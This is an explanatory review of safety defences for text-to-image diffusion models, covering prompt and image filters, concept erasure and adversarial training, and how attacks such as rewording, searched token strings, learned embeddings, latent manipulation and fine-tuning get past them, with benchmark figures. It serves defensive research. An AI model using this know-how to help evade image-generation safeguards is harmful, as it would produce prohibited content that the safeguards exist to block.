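# Why safety defences for image-generation models fail against attacks they were not built for

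## What are the defences, what are the attacks, and what does it mean for a defence to generalise?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Two widely used examples are Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, and Midjourney, an online service. These models learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web, so they can also produce nudity, gore, the faces of real people and the styles of living artists. Developers and researchers add defences to prevent this. Some defences block a request or a finished picture. Others use concept erasure, which changes the model, or the way it generates images, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Attacks try to get around these defences to obtain the prohibited content, and a defence that stops one attack may do nothing against another that acts on a different part of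 the system.

An alternative is to keep such pictures out of the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion tried this for version 2.0, which took 150,000 hours of GPU time to train. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares versions 1.4 and 2.0 on I2P, a set of 4,703 real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the older model and 417 from the newer one. Because few groups can afford to retrain on that scale, and doing so removed only about half of these images, most research focuses on protecting existing models.

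### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides it into three components. A text encoder, usually a network named CLIP, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a text embedding, a list of numbers. A denoising network then works on the latent, a compressed version of the picture that begins as pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise in the latent, and the program subtracts a little of it. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into pixels. The half-finished latent at a given step is the image state.

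Text enters the denoising network at the cross-attention layers, which *MACE* (2024), a paper on erasing many concepts at once, calls the "pivotal interface" between text and image. Two weight matrices turn each token's embedding $c$ into a key $W_k c$ and a value $W_v c$. The layer compares each key with the picture so far, and the better the key matches a region, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds there. The other layers take no direct input from the text. They include self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another. Gandikota and colleagues found that, in pictures of cars, cross-attention contributed to the car only if the word "car" was in the prompt, while self-attention contributed to the car's features with or without the word. So part of what the model has learned about how a car looks is in layers that the prompt does not reach directly.

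Most systems strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans set out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training the developers drop the text from some examples at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the network makes two noise predictions for the same image state $z_t$, one with the text embedding $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program combines them:

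$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

The difference in brackets is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and the guidance scale $\alpha$, a number above 1, amplifies it. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a defence paper with a broad comparison of methods, uses fifty steps and a scale of 7.5 when measuring image quality. Each step includes a prediction made without the prompt.

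### Where each defence acts

A prompt filter checks the prompt before it reaches the text encoder. The simplest kind compares the prompt with a list of forbidden words. A classifier filter uses features that a network extracts from the whole text, so it can flag a sentence that contains no listed word. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters, including both of these kinds, on a benchmark of 6,432 prompts in fourteen harm categories. An image filter classifies each finished picture and withholds those it labels harmful; the first release of Stable Diffusion came with one. Neither prompt filters nor image filters change the generator, so it can still draw anything it could draw before.

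Two well-known defences leave the weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour) alone and intervene during generation. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add a third noise prediction to each step, conditioned on a text $s$ that lists twenty unwanted things, among them violence, nudity and drug use. In their method, SLD for short, the combined prediction becomes

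$$\epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) - \gamma]$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaled copy of $\epsilon(z_t, s) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)$, the direction in which the unwanted text would pull the picture. Subtracting it steers the image away. SLD applies $\gamma$ only to those parts of the prediction that a threshold marks as heading towards the unwanted concept, and only after a few warm-up steps, so that a harmless picture keeps its composition.

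*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) acts a stage earlier, mainly on the text embedding. It uses the embeddings of unsafe keywords to define a subspace, a flat region of the embedding space. It then leaves out each token of the prompt in turn and measures how far the rest of the prompt lies from that region. If leaving out a token markedly increases the distance, SAFREE projects that token's embedding onto directions at right angles to the unsafe ones. It also adjusts how many denoising steps use the modified embedding, and weakens related features in the latent.

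The next group edits the weights by direct calculation. Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, replaces the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) starts from a set $E$ of concepts to erase and a set $P$ to preserve, and finds the new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c \in E} \lVert Wc - v^*_c \rVert^2 + \sum_{c \in P} \lVert Wc - W_{\text{old}}\,c \rVert^2$$

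Here $v^*_c$ is the output the old matrix gives for a harmless substitute, such as an empty text. The first sum redirects the erased concepts to their substitutes, and the second keeps the outputs for everything in $P$ close to what they were. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so UCE needs no training run.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that a model edited with UCE still draws the erased concept in response to certain other embeddings. Their method, RECE, calculates such an embedding from the edited matrices, erases that too, and repeats. For nudity it runs three rounds, and the whole edit takes about three seconds. On I2P, a detector counted 646 nude body parts in the unedited model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative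 Models* (2026), MACE can erase up to a hundred concepts at once by training a small add-on module (a LoRA adapter) for each concept and then fusing the adapters into the model with a closed-form calculation. MACE also uses the model's own cross-attention maps to direct the erasure, according to *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024).

Fine-tuning reaches a similar end through further training. Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the method of Gandikota and colleagues. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy for 1,000 steps until that copy's prediction for the concept $c$ approaches

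$$\epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(z_t, c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the frozen model's prediction and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed: on receiving the concept's name, the trained model moves away from the concept. There are two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and erases a concept chiefly when the prompt names it, which suits the style of a particular artist. ESD-u changes the other layers and erases the concept whatever the prompt, which Gandikota and colleagues recommend for nudity, because nudity often turns up in response to prompts that never mention it.

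Kim and Qi summarise three other fine-tuning methods that recur in comparisons. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) weakens the model's attention to the concept, AC maps the concept onto a more general one, and SalUn changes only the weights that most influence the concept.

None of these fine-tuning methods trains against attacks, but AdvUnlearn and STEREO do. AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the text encoder, not the denoising network, on adversarial prompts generated during training. STEREO alternates between searching for tokens that bring the concept back and erasing it again. Such adversarial training is still uncommon, and it often protects against only one family of attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seventeen methods that edit the model and found that only three, including AdvUnlearn, addressed adversarial prompts. The rest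 dealt only with prompts that openly ask for the prohibited content.

### Five families of attack

What an attacker can do depends first on their access to the model. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an attacker can only supply inputs and see the finished images. With gray-box access, they can also access the intermediate output of each denoising step, but not the weights. With white-box access, which is usual for openly released models, they can access the weights, the code and all internal values.

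To judge whether a defence generalises, it is more useful to sort attacks by the part of the system they act on, because that determines which defences they must get past. Surveys commonly sort them by the attacker's access or by how much of the prompt they alter.

| Attack family | Acts on | Named attacks | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent wording | The prompt, as readable text | DACA, PGJ, MJA | Black-box |
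| Searched token strings | The prompt, as a sequence of tokens | SneakyPrompt, PEZ, MMA, Ring-A-Bell (RAB), P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk (UDA) | From black-box to white-box |
| Learned embeddings | The text embedding | CCE, textual inversion | White-box |
| Image state | The latent, or a supplied picture | TINA+, diffusion completion, inpainting | Mostly white-box or gray-box |
| Weights | The model's parameters | Fine-tuning | Permission to change the weights |

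Prompt attacks can use fluent wording or searched strings, and the difference matters for filters. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* classes DACA, PGJ and MJA as attacks that rely on a language model to write readable sentences that imply the prohibited content without naming it. It classes MMA and SneakyPrompt as pseudoword attacks, because their optimised prompts contain invented words that look meaningless to a person but still carry the prohibited meaning once the text encoder has processed them.

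Attacks that search for a prompt string differ in the access they need. Kim and Qi report that P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk use the denoising network of the model under attack, while PEZ, MMA and Ring-A-Bell use a text encoder or some other stand-in. Both kinds produce text that can be entered in any prompt box, so operators of closed services have to account for strings found on open models. However, a string that works on one model may fail on another.

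A learned embedding does not correspond to any word. Textual inversion, which many people use innocently to teach a model a new face or object, and CCE (*Circumventing Concept Erasure*) both supply the numbers that the text encoder would otherwise produce, so a prompt filter has no text to check.

Attacks on the image state act later in the generation process. TINA+ uses no text. Diffusion completion acts on a generation that is already under way, and a related test, noise-based probing, disturbs the latent between steps. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) tests its own defence against both. Inpainting also acts on the image state, since it fills in part of a picture that the user supplies. It is an ordinary editing function, so an attacker needs only black-box access to a service that offers it.

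The last family of attacks changes the model's weights and requires no ill intent. After a concept has been erased from a model, a hobbyist or a company may train the model further on harmless pictures for an ordinary purpose, and the concept may come back as a side effect. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses the term "erasure persistence" for a method's ability to keep a concept suppressed after such training, and finds that this ability has received little attention in existing methods.

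For a closed service, then, the main concerns are fluent wording and searched strings, as well as inpainting if the service accepts pictures. Learned embeddings, the other attacks on the image state, and fine-tuning become serious once the weights are public.

Making a model's weights public also makes some defences easy to remove. Gandikota and colleagues point out that the image filter in the first Stable Diffusion release was easy to disable because the code was public as well. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica, a website with its own image generator, returned pictures that Stable Diffusion's filter would have withheld. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that a developer can also remove guidance from an open model. The remaining defences edit or fine-tune the weights themselves. Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD because, they argued, a user who holds the weights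 still cannot get around it. Attacks through embeddings, the image state and further training test that claim.

### What counts as generalising

A defence generalises to an attack family if the attack success rate for that family stays low even though no one used that family to design, train or tune the defence. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the prohibited content despite the defence. Work on filters commonly uses the bypass rate, which counts every attempt that passes the filter, whether or not the resulting image is harmful.

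By this definition, to generalise, a defence must do more than stop new attacks from a familiar family. A defence trained on one kind of string found by search may also stop P4D and Ring-A-Bell, which is useful, but those attacks target the same part of the system.

It is not always obvious whether an attack family "played no part" in building a defence. SAFREE involves no training, but Yoon and colleagues justify its design by observing that optimised prompts, even unreadable ones, end up in the same embedding space as ordinary prompts. Because these prompts shaped the method, good results against them show that it works as designed, but not whether it generalises. AdvUnlearn and STEREO train against text-side attacks, so the clearest unseen families for them are attacks on the image state and on the weights. ESD and UCE were built without using any attacks, so every family is unseen for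 them.

A low success rate also needs to be compared with the attack's rate on an undefended model. Xiang and colleagues used seven attacks to obtain Van Gogh's style from undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the attacks succeeded in 40 to 96 per cent of attempts. A rate of zero for any of the seven on a defended model is therefore evidence that the defence works against that attack. For nudity, however, CCE succeeded in 3.5 per cent of attempts on the undefended model and 46.5 per cent after ESD was applied. The undefended rate is therefore a useful check on whether an attack works, but not an upper limit on its success against a defended model.

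Generalisation can also mean that a defence still works on a new harm category or a new base model. Both are separate from generalising to unseen attacks, because a defence can do either and still fail against an unseen family of attacks.

A defence can fail without an attacker when the category of content changes. Zhang and colleagues applied SPEED, an editing method, to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the share of risky prompts that still produced at least one harmful image out of two. The share fell from 91.4 to 20.1 per cent for politically sensitive content, but rose from 82.6 to 85.4 per cent for copyright infringement. In the same tests, RECE could not complete either task because its edit left the model unusable.

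The evidence on defences comes largely from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a base model from 2022. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) gathers twelve defences into a common testing library. Eleven of them run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the twelfth, SLD, uses a variant of it. Newer models are not safer to begin with. On the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* benchmark, 79.0 per cent of the prompts produced a harmful image on version 1.4, compared with 92.3 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.

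Some defences are easier to transfer to new models than others. Yoon and colleagues applied SAFREE to the larger SDXL and to Stable Diffusion 3. MACE, however, depends on the denoising schedule of a diffusion model, so it does not apply to autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise (*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* excludes it from its comparisons). *Obliviate* (2026) offers an erasure method for autoregressive models, but the best strength setting differs between them. A moderate strength gave the best balance between erasure and image quality on Liquid. On Emu3-Gen, stronger settings erased more but badly damaged image quality, and Janus-Pro needed a higher range than Liquid.

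## Do prompt and image filters stop attacks they were not designed for?

Filters don't change the generator, so they can protect only against what they recognise in the prompt or the finished picture. Zhang and colleagues compared prompt filters with image filters by adding two of each to Stable Diffusion 1.4, first one at a time and then all together, and running the T2I-RiskyPrompt prompts through each setup. As in their tests of editing methods, they counted a prompt as a failure if at least one of its two images was harmful and got through.

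The prompt filters were a keyword list and a text classifier. One image filter detected sexual images, and the other, Q16, detected other kinds of offensive imagery. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced a harmful image, for three of the fourteen categories and on average.

| Filter | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos | Average, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
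| None | 97.6 | 67.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 |
| Keyword list | 2.1 | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.9 |
| Text classifier | 1.3 | 26.1 | 62.7 | 17.0 |
| Sexual-image detector | 17.2 | 67.0 | 73.7 | 66.2 |
| Q16 | 83.4 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 51.0 |
| All four | 0.0 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Both prompt filters did far better than either image filter. Zhang and colleagues think this is because risky prompts usually contain a few telltale words, whereas a harmful picture can take many forms. For bloody content and drug crimes, a single keyword was enough to identify about 90 per cent of the prompts. Each image filter worked only on the kind of picture its makers designed it for, and neither did much to stop logos.

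The keyword list had an advantage it would not have in ordinary use, because it was built from the benchmark's own prompts. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, extract keywords from those prompts. They kept the twenty most frequent words for most categories, and every name that occurred for politicians, logos and cartoon characters. The figure of 11.9 per cent therefore measures how well the list fits the prompts it came from. Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) found in *JailbreakDiffBench* that a ready-made list did much worse on other prompts, catching only 15.6 per cent of the harmful ones.

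The risk ratio also doesn't measure how often a filter blocks harmless requests. The T2I-RiskyPrompt list includes "dark", "dirt", "ants" and "sword", so it would block many of them. The text classifier also blocks harmless text. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier on harmless photo captions from COCO, a standard image collection, and it blocked 35 per cent of them.

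### The same filters under attack

Zhang and colleagues then reworked the benchmark's prompts using five published attacks, two that use pseudowords (MMA and SneakyPrompt) and three that produce fluent text (DACA, PGJ and MJA). Neither prompt filter was designed for these attacks. The word list came from plainly worded prompts, and the classifier was an existing general-purpose one.

Each filter was weak against attacks that the other handled well. MMA did well against the keyword list in many categories because it had replaced the listed words. But it did worse than any other attack against the text classifier, because the features of the altered prompt still carried the prohibited meaning. The fluent attacks did well against the text classifier, especially MJA, which uses metaphor and so only implies the harmful meaning. Zhang and colleagues published these results only as radar charts,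 one per filter, without averages, so they show the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

So there is no single answer to whether prompt filters generalise to unseen attacks. An operator who tested the text classifier only on MMA would have concluded that it does generalise, but testing only on MJA would have led to the opposite conclusion.

A good image filter should work equally well against every prompt attack, because the picture must still show the prohibited content however the attacker words the prompt. In the T2I-RiskyPrompt tests, though, all five attacks succeeded more often against the image filters than against the prompt filters. The image filters probably recognised too little prohibited content to begin with, since they had also let through most of the plainly worded prompts.

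Some image filters catch far more harmful pictures than others. Jin and colleagues tested seven filters on about 11,400 AI-generated pictures that people had labelled. GPT-4o, used as an image filter, caught 86.4 per cent of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 2.9 per cent of the harmless ones. Q16 caught 41.0 per cent of the harmful pictures, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 4.0 per cent.

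How well such a model detects harmful pictures depends heavily on how precisely the operator can tell it what to look for. When Zhang and colleagues gave six smaller vision-language models only a general definition of each category, the models identified between 59 and 76 per cent of harmful pictures on average. One of them improved from 71.0 to 91.8 per cent when its instructions described the harmful element expected in each picture. Annotators can write such descriptions for a benchmark because they already know what each prompt is meant to produce, but an operator facing a new prompt does not have one.

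Combining all four filters made the system more robust against the five attacks, but some still got through in some categories.

### Does odd text give an attack away?

MMA may perform poorly against the text classifier because the classifier recognises the prohibited meaning behind the invented words, as Zhang and colleagues argue. Alternatively, the classifier may be responding partly to the oddity of the text, since few people ask for a picture in a string of half-words. A filter that relied on such oddity would offer little protection against an attack written in normal English.

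Jin and colleagues tested ten prompt checkers on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 harmful prompts and 2,000 prompts from the MMA attack. The MMA prompts came in two versions: the original strings, and "sanitised" strings with the non-dictionary words removed. The table shows the percentage of each group that each checker flagged, which is the false positive rate for harmless prompts and the recall for the other groups.

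| Checker | Harmless prompts | Ordinary sexual prompts | MMA, original | MMA, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 1.6 | 30.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| DistilBERT text checker | 2.2 | 75.6 | 98.2 | 95.2 |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 14.6 | 86.9 | 98.1 | 93.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.1 | 69.7 | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| Google moderation | 9.6 | 71.4 | 83.5 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 87.9 |
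| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 6.7 | 84.3 | 97.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.8 | 92.5 | 99.1 | 87.5 |

GPT-4o had the highest recall on the original strings, at 99.1 per cent, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. A checker that rejects so much will catch most attacks of any kind. GPT-4o's instructions, printed in the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench*, were to flag famous people and copyrighted characters as well as sexual or violent content, which may account for some of the false positives. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, had nearly the same recall on MMA with a false positive rate of 2.2 per cent.

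Removing the non-dictionary words lowered GPT-4o's recall by 11.6 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 10.6. The drop could have occurred because these checkers had been responding to the oddity of the text, or because the invented words carry part of the prohibited meaning and removing them left less of it to detect. Even without those words, the prompt is not normal English but a jumble of dictionary words. The size of the drop therefore does not show how much each factor contributes.

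MMA prompts mostly seek sexual content and are designed to avoid detection, yet every checker in the table except the word list flagged the original MMA strings more often than it flagged ordinary sexual prompts. DistilBERT flagged 98.2 per cent of the MMA strings, 75.6 per cent of the ordinary sexual prompts and only 23.2 per cent of prompts about illegal activities, so it is probably responding to something about the disguise. Another possible explanation is that the attack packs a prompt with fragments that have strong sexual associations. An MMA string that Qi and colleagues print as an example does contain several explicit dictionary words.

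Qi and colleagues also measured how far apart different kinds of prompt lie in the embedding space of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two groups have the same distribution and grows as they separate. Harmless captions and readable harmful prompts were 0.496 apart. MMA strings were 0.993 from the harmless captions and 1.000 from the readable harmful prompts. The strings were no closer to the other harmful prompts than to the harmless captions, which suggests that the form of the text, rather than its harmful meaning, accounts for much of the separation.

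These results make it likely, though not certain, that some detectors work partly by recognising odd text. A direct test would give the detectors harmless gibberish and count the false alarms. Both studies instead used ordinary harmless prompts, with Jin and colleagues using real users' requests and Qi and colleagues using photo captions. In any case, high recall on MMA is evidence only about strings found by search, so fluent rewording needs a separate test.

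### Passing the filters and producing a harmful image

Jin and colleagues ran such a test on a complete system, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter and a classifier called the Multihead Detector as the image filter. They attacked it with reworked versions of 400 harmful prompts. They then used GPT-4o to label the images that got through as harmful or not, and five human annotators checked the labels.

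The supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* defines the bypass rate and the attack success rate so that they differ by a single factor. For $N$ attack prompts $p$, with $D(p)$ the picture that the model produces,

$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p C_p(p)\,C_i(D(p))$$

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p C_p(p)\,C_i(D(p))\,J(D(p))$$

$C_p$ is 1 if the prompt filter accepts the prompt, $C_i$ is 1 if the image filter accepts the picture, and $J$ is 1 if the judge labels the picture harmful. The two rates can be far apart, as the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (in per cent) show.

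| Attack | Family | Bypass rate | Success rate | Success rate confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | Fluent wording | 57.0 | 8.25 | 8.0 |
| PGJ | Fluent wording | 51.75 | 5.75 | 5.5 |
| SneakyPrompt | Searched strings | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.75 |
| MMA | Searched strings | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Ring-A-Bell | Searched strings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

DACA, which rewrites prompts in fluent language, gets past the filters far more often than SneakyPrompt, which searches for strings that evade them, but the two attacks have almost the same success rate. Of the 228 DACA prompts that passed both filters, only 33 produced a harmful picture. The rewording had removed so much of the original meaning that the model usually produced an acceptable picture, and in those cases letting the prompt through was correct.

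By contrast, few of the searched strings passed, but every one that did produced a picture the judge considered harmful. The pass rate and the rate of harmful pictures are identical for all three of these attacks on all seven models. This is surprising, because one would expect at least a few of the strings that passed to produce harmless pictures. Jin and colleagues attribute the low rate for Ring-A-Bell to its random tokens, which a language model can easily spot. This further supports the idea that odd text makes an attack easier to detect.

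Jin and colleagues' definition of a successful attack requires the picture to match the original prohibited request, but their formula for the success rate omits this condition. The formula is therefore slightly broader than the definition, because it also counts harmful pictures of something else.

The results are encouraging for operators. Two filters in series kept the success rates of all five attacks below 9 per cent, although neither filter is perfect and the attacks come from two different families. On the newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, no attack's success rate exceeded 8.25 per cent.

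How much of this protection came from the filters is less clear. The filters evidently stopped the searched strings, but much of the protection against fluent wording came from the attacks' own loss of meaning. In the separate test of image filters, the Multihead Detector caught only 53.5 per cent of harmful pictures. If it performed equally well here, the DACA prompts that got past GPT-4o-mini would have produced harmful pictures in about 18 per cent of attempts, and the image filter would have removed roughly half of them. That is a useful reduction, but more than 80 per cent of the attempts would have failed for other reasons. The published table does not include results for the same attacks without filters, which would have shown how much the filters contributed.

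The larger limitation is that the attacks were probably not adaptive. Jin and colleagues present all five as existing methods and describe no tuning against GPT-4o-mini or the Multihead Detector. SneakyPrompt may be an exception because it revises a prompt until a filter accepts it, but they do not say which filter they used for this. An attacker who knew the pipeline would look for wording that keeps more of the prohibited meaning and still seems innocent. The 57 per cent bypass rate shows that the filters leave room for such a search, but the success rates do not show how well it would work. These rates are also per prompt, so an operator has to allow for a determined user who submits many prompts.

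Confusion over what these numbers measure has already affected later work. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks images during generation. At the last two denoising steps, it decodes the latent into a provisional image and checks for nudity and violence. If it finds either, it generates five repairs of the affected region and accepts the best one only if it improves the safety score without degrading the image or departing from the prompt.

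Dhoot and colleagues report that GuardPaint reduced the success rate of DACA attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 8.25 to 1.94 per cent, and of SneakyPrompt attacks on FLUX.1 from 8.25 to 6.99 per cent. They took the starting figures from *JailbreakDiffBench* and call them the rates of the undefended model, but those rates already include the effect of GPT-4o-mini and the Multihead Detector. The figures before and after may therefore come from different systems, and the gap between them is not a sound measure of what GuardPaint adds. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the checker works could try to deceive it, and that its thresholds will need recalibration as new attack families appear.

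### Newer guards and unfamiliar attacks

SafeGuider, by Qi and colleagues, is one of several recent guards whose developers report tests on attacks outside the training data. It replaces the usual text classifier with one that works on the text encoder's output. The encoder, CLIP, adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and the embedding of that marker summarises the whole text. A small three-layer network converts this embedding into a safety score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the prompt goes to the image generator unchanged. If not, SafeGuider searches for words to remove so that the remaining prompt scores at least 0.8 and stays reasonably close to the original meaning. The user then receives an image instead of a refusal.

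Qi and colleagues assembled 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 readable harmful prompts and 2,000 MMA strings, and trained the network on about 80 per cent of them. They then tested it on collections not used in training. It failed to flag 5.48 per cent of the sexual prompts in I2P, while OpenAI's moderation service missed 91.0 per cent. For harmful prompts in the other collections, the two miss rates were 2.78 and 33.0 per cent on SneakyPrompt, 0.46 and 70.2 per cent on P4D, and 0.01 and 25.9 per cent on Ring-A-Bell.

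These results are strong, but the test collections are new examples of familiar kinds of attack. SafeGuider's training data already contained both readable prompts and strings found by search. P4D and Ring-A-Bell were not in that data, but they belong to the same family as MMA, which was. The tests therefore show that SafeGuider generalises within two attack families, but not that it generalises to an unseen one.

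The network could also have learned in part to tell photo captions from image-generator prompts. Qi and colleagues used photo captions as the harmless examples both to train it and to measure its false positives, with rates of 0.70 and 0.15 per cent. Unlike captions, real requests to an image generator often list styles, lighting effects and artists' names, as do many of the readable harmful prompts. A test on harmless requests from real users, like those in *JailbreakDiffBench*, would show whether the network had learned this difference. Some of the I2P prompts that count as misses for other filters may also be harmless, since Jin and colleagues found many labelling errors in that collection.

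The 5.48 per cent figure covers only the first stage, which decides whether a prompt is unsafe. Users care about the picture generated after SafeGuider rewrites the prompt. On the I2P sexual prompts, the complete system removed 83.3 per cent of the nudity that a detector found in the undefended model's images, and on P4D it removed 82.6 per cent. A flagged prompt could therefore still lead to an explicit picture.

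An independent test supports this. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested SafeGuider on four categories of harmful prompt and found that 8.33 per cent of its images were unsafe on average, compared with 38.19 per cent for undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4. SafeGuider's rate for sexual prompts was 11.44 per cent. SafeGuider was still a large improvement over no defence, but the test used plainly harmful prompts and no attacks.

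Qi and colleagues went further than most filter developers by testing an adaptive attack. They gave the attacker full knowledge of SafeGuider and used an optimisation method to balance getting past the safety network with producing explicit images. When evasion was the only aim, 7.34 per cent of prompts got past, but only 13.33 per cent of those yielded an explicit image, an overall success rate of 0.98 per cent. The best compromise succeeded in 1.84 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.46 per cent without adaptation. The DACA results showed a similar trade-off, in which prompts that looked innocent had usually lost their harmful content.

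This test covers attackers who can enter only text. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that someone who altered the embedding directly could evade the safety network, but they exclude this case because no valid prompt would correspond to the altered embedding. That argument holds for a closed service. With an open model, however, attackers can use learned embeddings without needing a prompt, and Qi and colleagues did not test SafeGuider against such attacks.

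PromptSafe, from Jing and colleagues, combines a prompt classifier with a form of guidance. The guidance is a soft prompt, a learned vector placed in front of the user's text embedding. To train it, Jing and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite harmful prompts as safe ones with a similar meaning, and kept 572 pairs. Training adjusts the vector $v^*$ so that, when it precedes a harmful prompt, the denoising network's noise prediction moves towards the prediction for the safe version and away from the original. The classifier then acts as a gate. It gives each prompt a toxicity score $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the system adds

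$$v' = \gamma\,v^*$$

to the input. A clearly harmful prompt receives almost the full correction and a harmless one almost none, so a mistaken score changes the picture to some degree but does not block it.

PromptSafe's training pairs covered sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, and it reduced the average share of unsafe images in those categories from 38.19 to 2.36 per cent. In five I2P categories absent from the training pairs, such as self-harm and hate, the share fell from 14.5 to 2.0 per cent. This shows that PromptSafe generalises to new kinds of content, but not that it generalises to new attacks.

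MMA is the most informative of the attack tests. Its strings produced unsafe images in 88.0 per cent of cases on the undefended model and 1.5 per cent with PromptSafe. Since the soft prompt was trained on readable sentences and their rewrites, this is better evidence of protection against an unseen family of attacks than SafeGuider's results. However, the gate was trained on existing collections of unsafe prompts, which may have included searched strings like MMA's, so the attack may not have been new to the whole system. Jing and colleagues also tested CogMorph and RT-Attack, and PromptSafe reduced their success rates from 13.75 to 1.25 per cent and from 8.40 to 0.42 per cent respectively. These are weaker tests because the attacks rarely worked on the undefended model. Jing and colleagues also used the same image checker to select the safe rewrites and to score the final images, which could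 favour PromptSafe over its rivals.

PromptSafe weakened when Jing and colleagues tested it against two attacks that require white-box access, where the attacker knows how the system works. Before the attacks, 6.25 per cent of its images were unsafe. Interfering with the training of the soft prompt raised this to 9.13 per cent, and attacking the gate through small changes to the text embedding raised it to 11.00 per cent. The second attack cut the gate's accuracy on harmful prompts from 99.13 to 69.63 per cent. It also cut the gate's average toxicity score for those prompts from 0.99 to 0.59, so the system applied only a little over half of the correction. Images for harmless prompts also got worse, because the gate gave those prompts higher scores.

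## Do defences trained on adversarial prompts resist attacks of other kinds?

PromptSafe's gate became much less accurate once an attacker could alter the text embedding. Concept erasure changes the model itself, so in principle it could also protect against altered embeddings. But ordinary erasure mainly breaks the link between a concept and its name, and other inputs can still bring the concept back. Three methods from 2024, AdvUnlearn, RECE and STEREO, search for such inputs while editing the model and then erase those as well. This helps most against attacks that resemble the search. AdvUnlearn stops almost every attack that searches for a prompt, but it often fails against learned embeddings. STEREO largely stops both, but neither method reliably stops attacks that use no text.

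### What the three methods search for, and what they change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, based AdvUnlearn on the long-standing practice of training image classifiers on deliberately misleading pictures. In each of 1,000 training iterations, the program first holds the model fixed and searches for a short addition to the name of the concept being erased that makes the edited model behave as the original did. This addition is a learned embedding rather than a real word. The program then trains the model to move away from the concept even when the addition is present. The next iteration starts a new search against the changed model.

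The second part minimises

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde{c}) - \epsilon_0(z_t, \tilde{c}) \rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training. The first term is ESD's training loss, with the adversarial version $c^*$ in place of the concept's plain name. The second term compares the model with the frozen original on harmless prompts $\tilde{c}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that comparison counts. Zhang and colleagues used 243 harmless prompts, each asking for a photo of some ordinary object, after a language model had removed any related to the erased concept.

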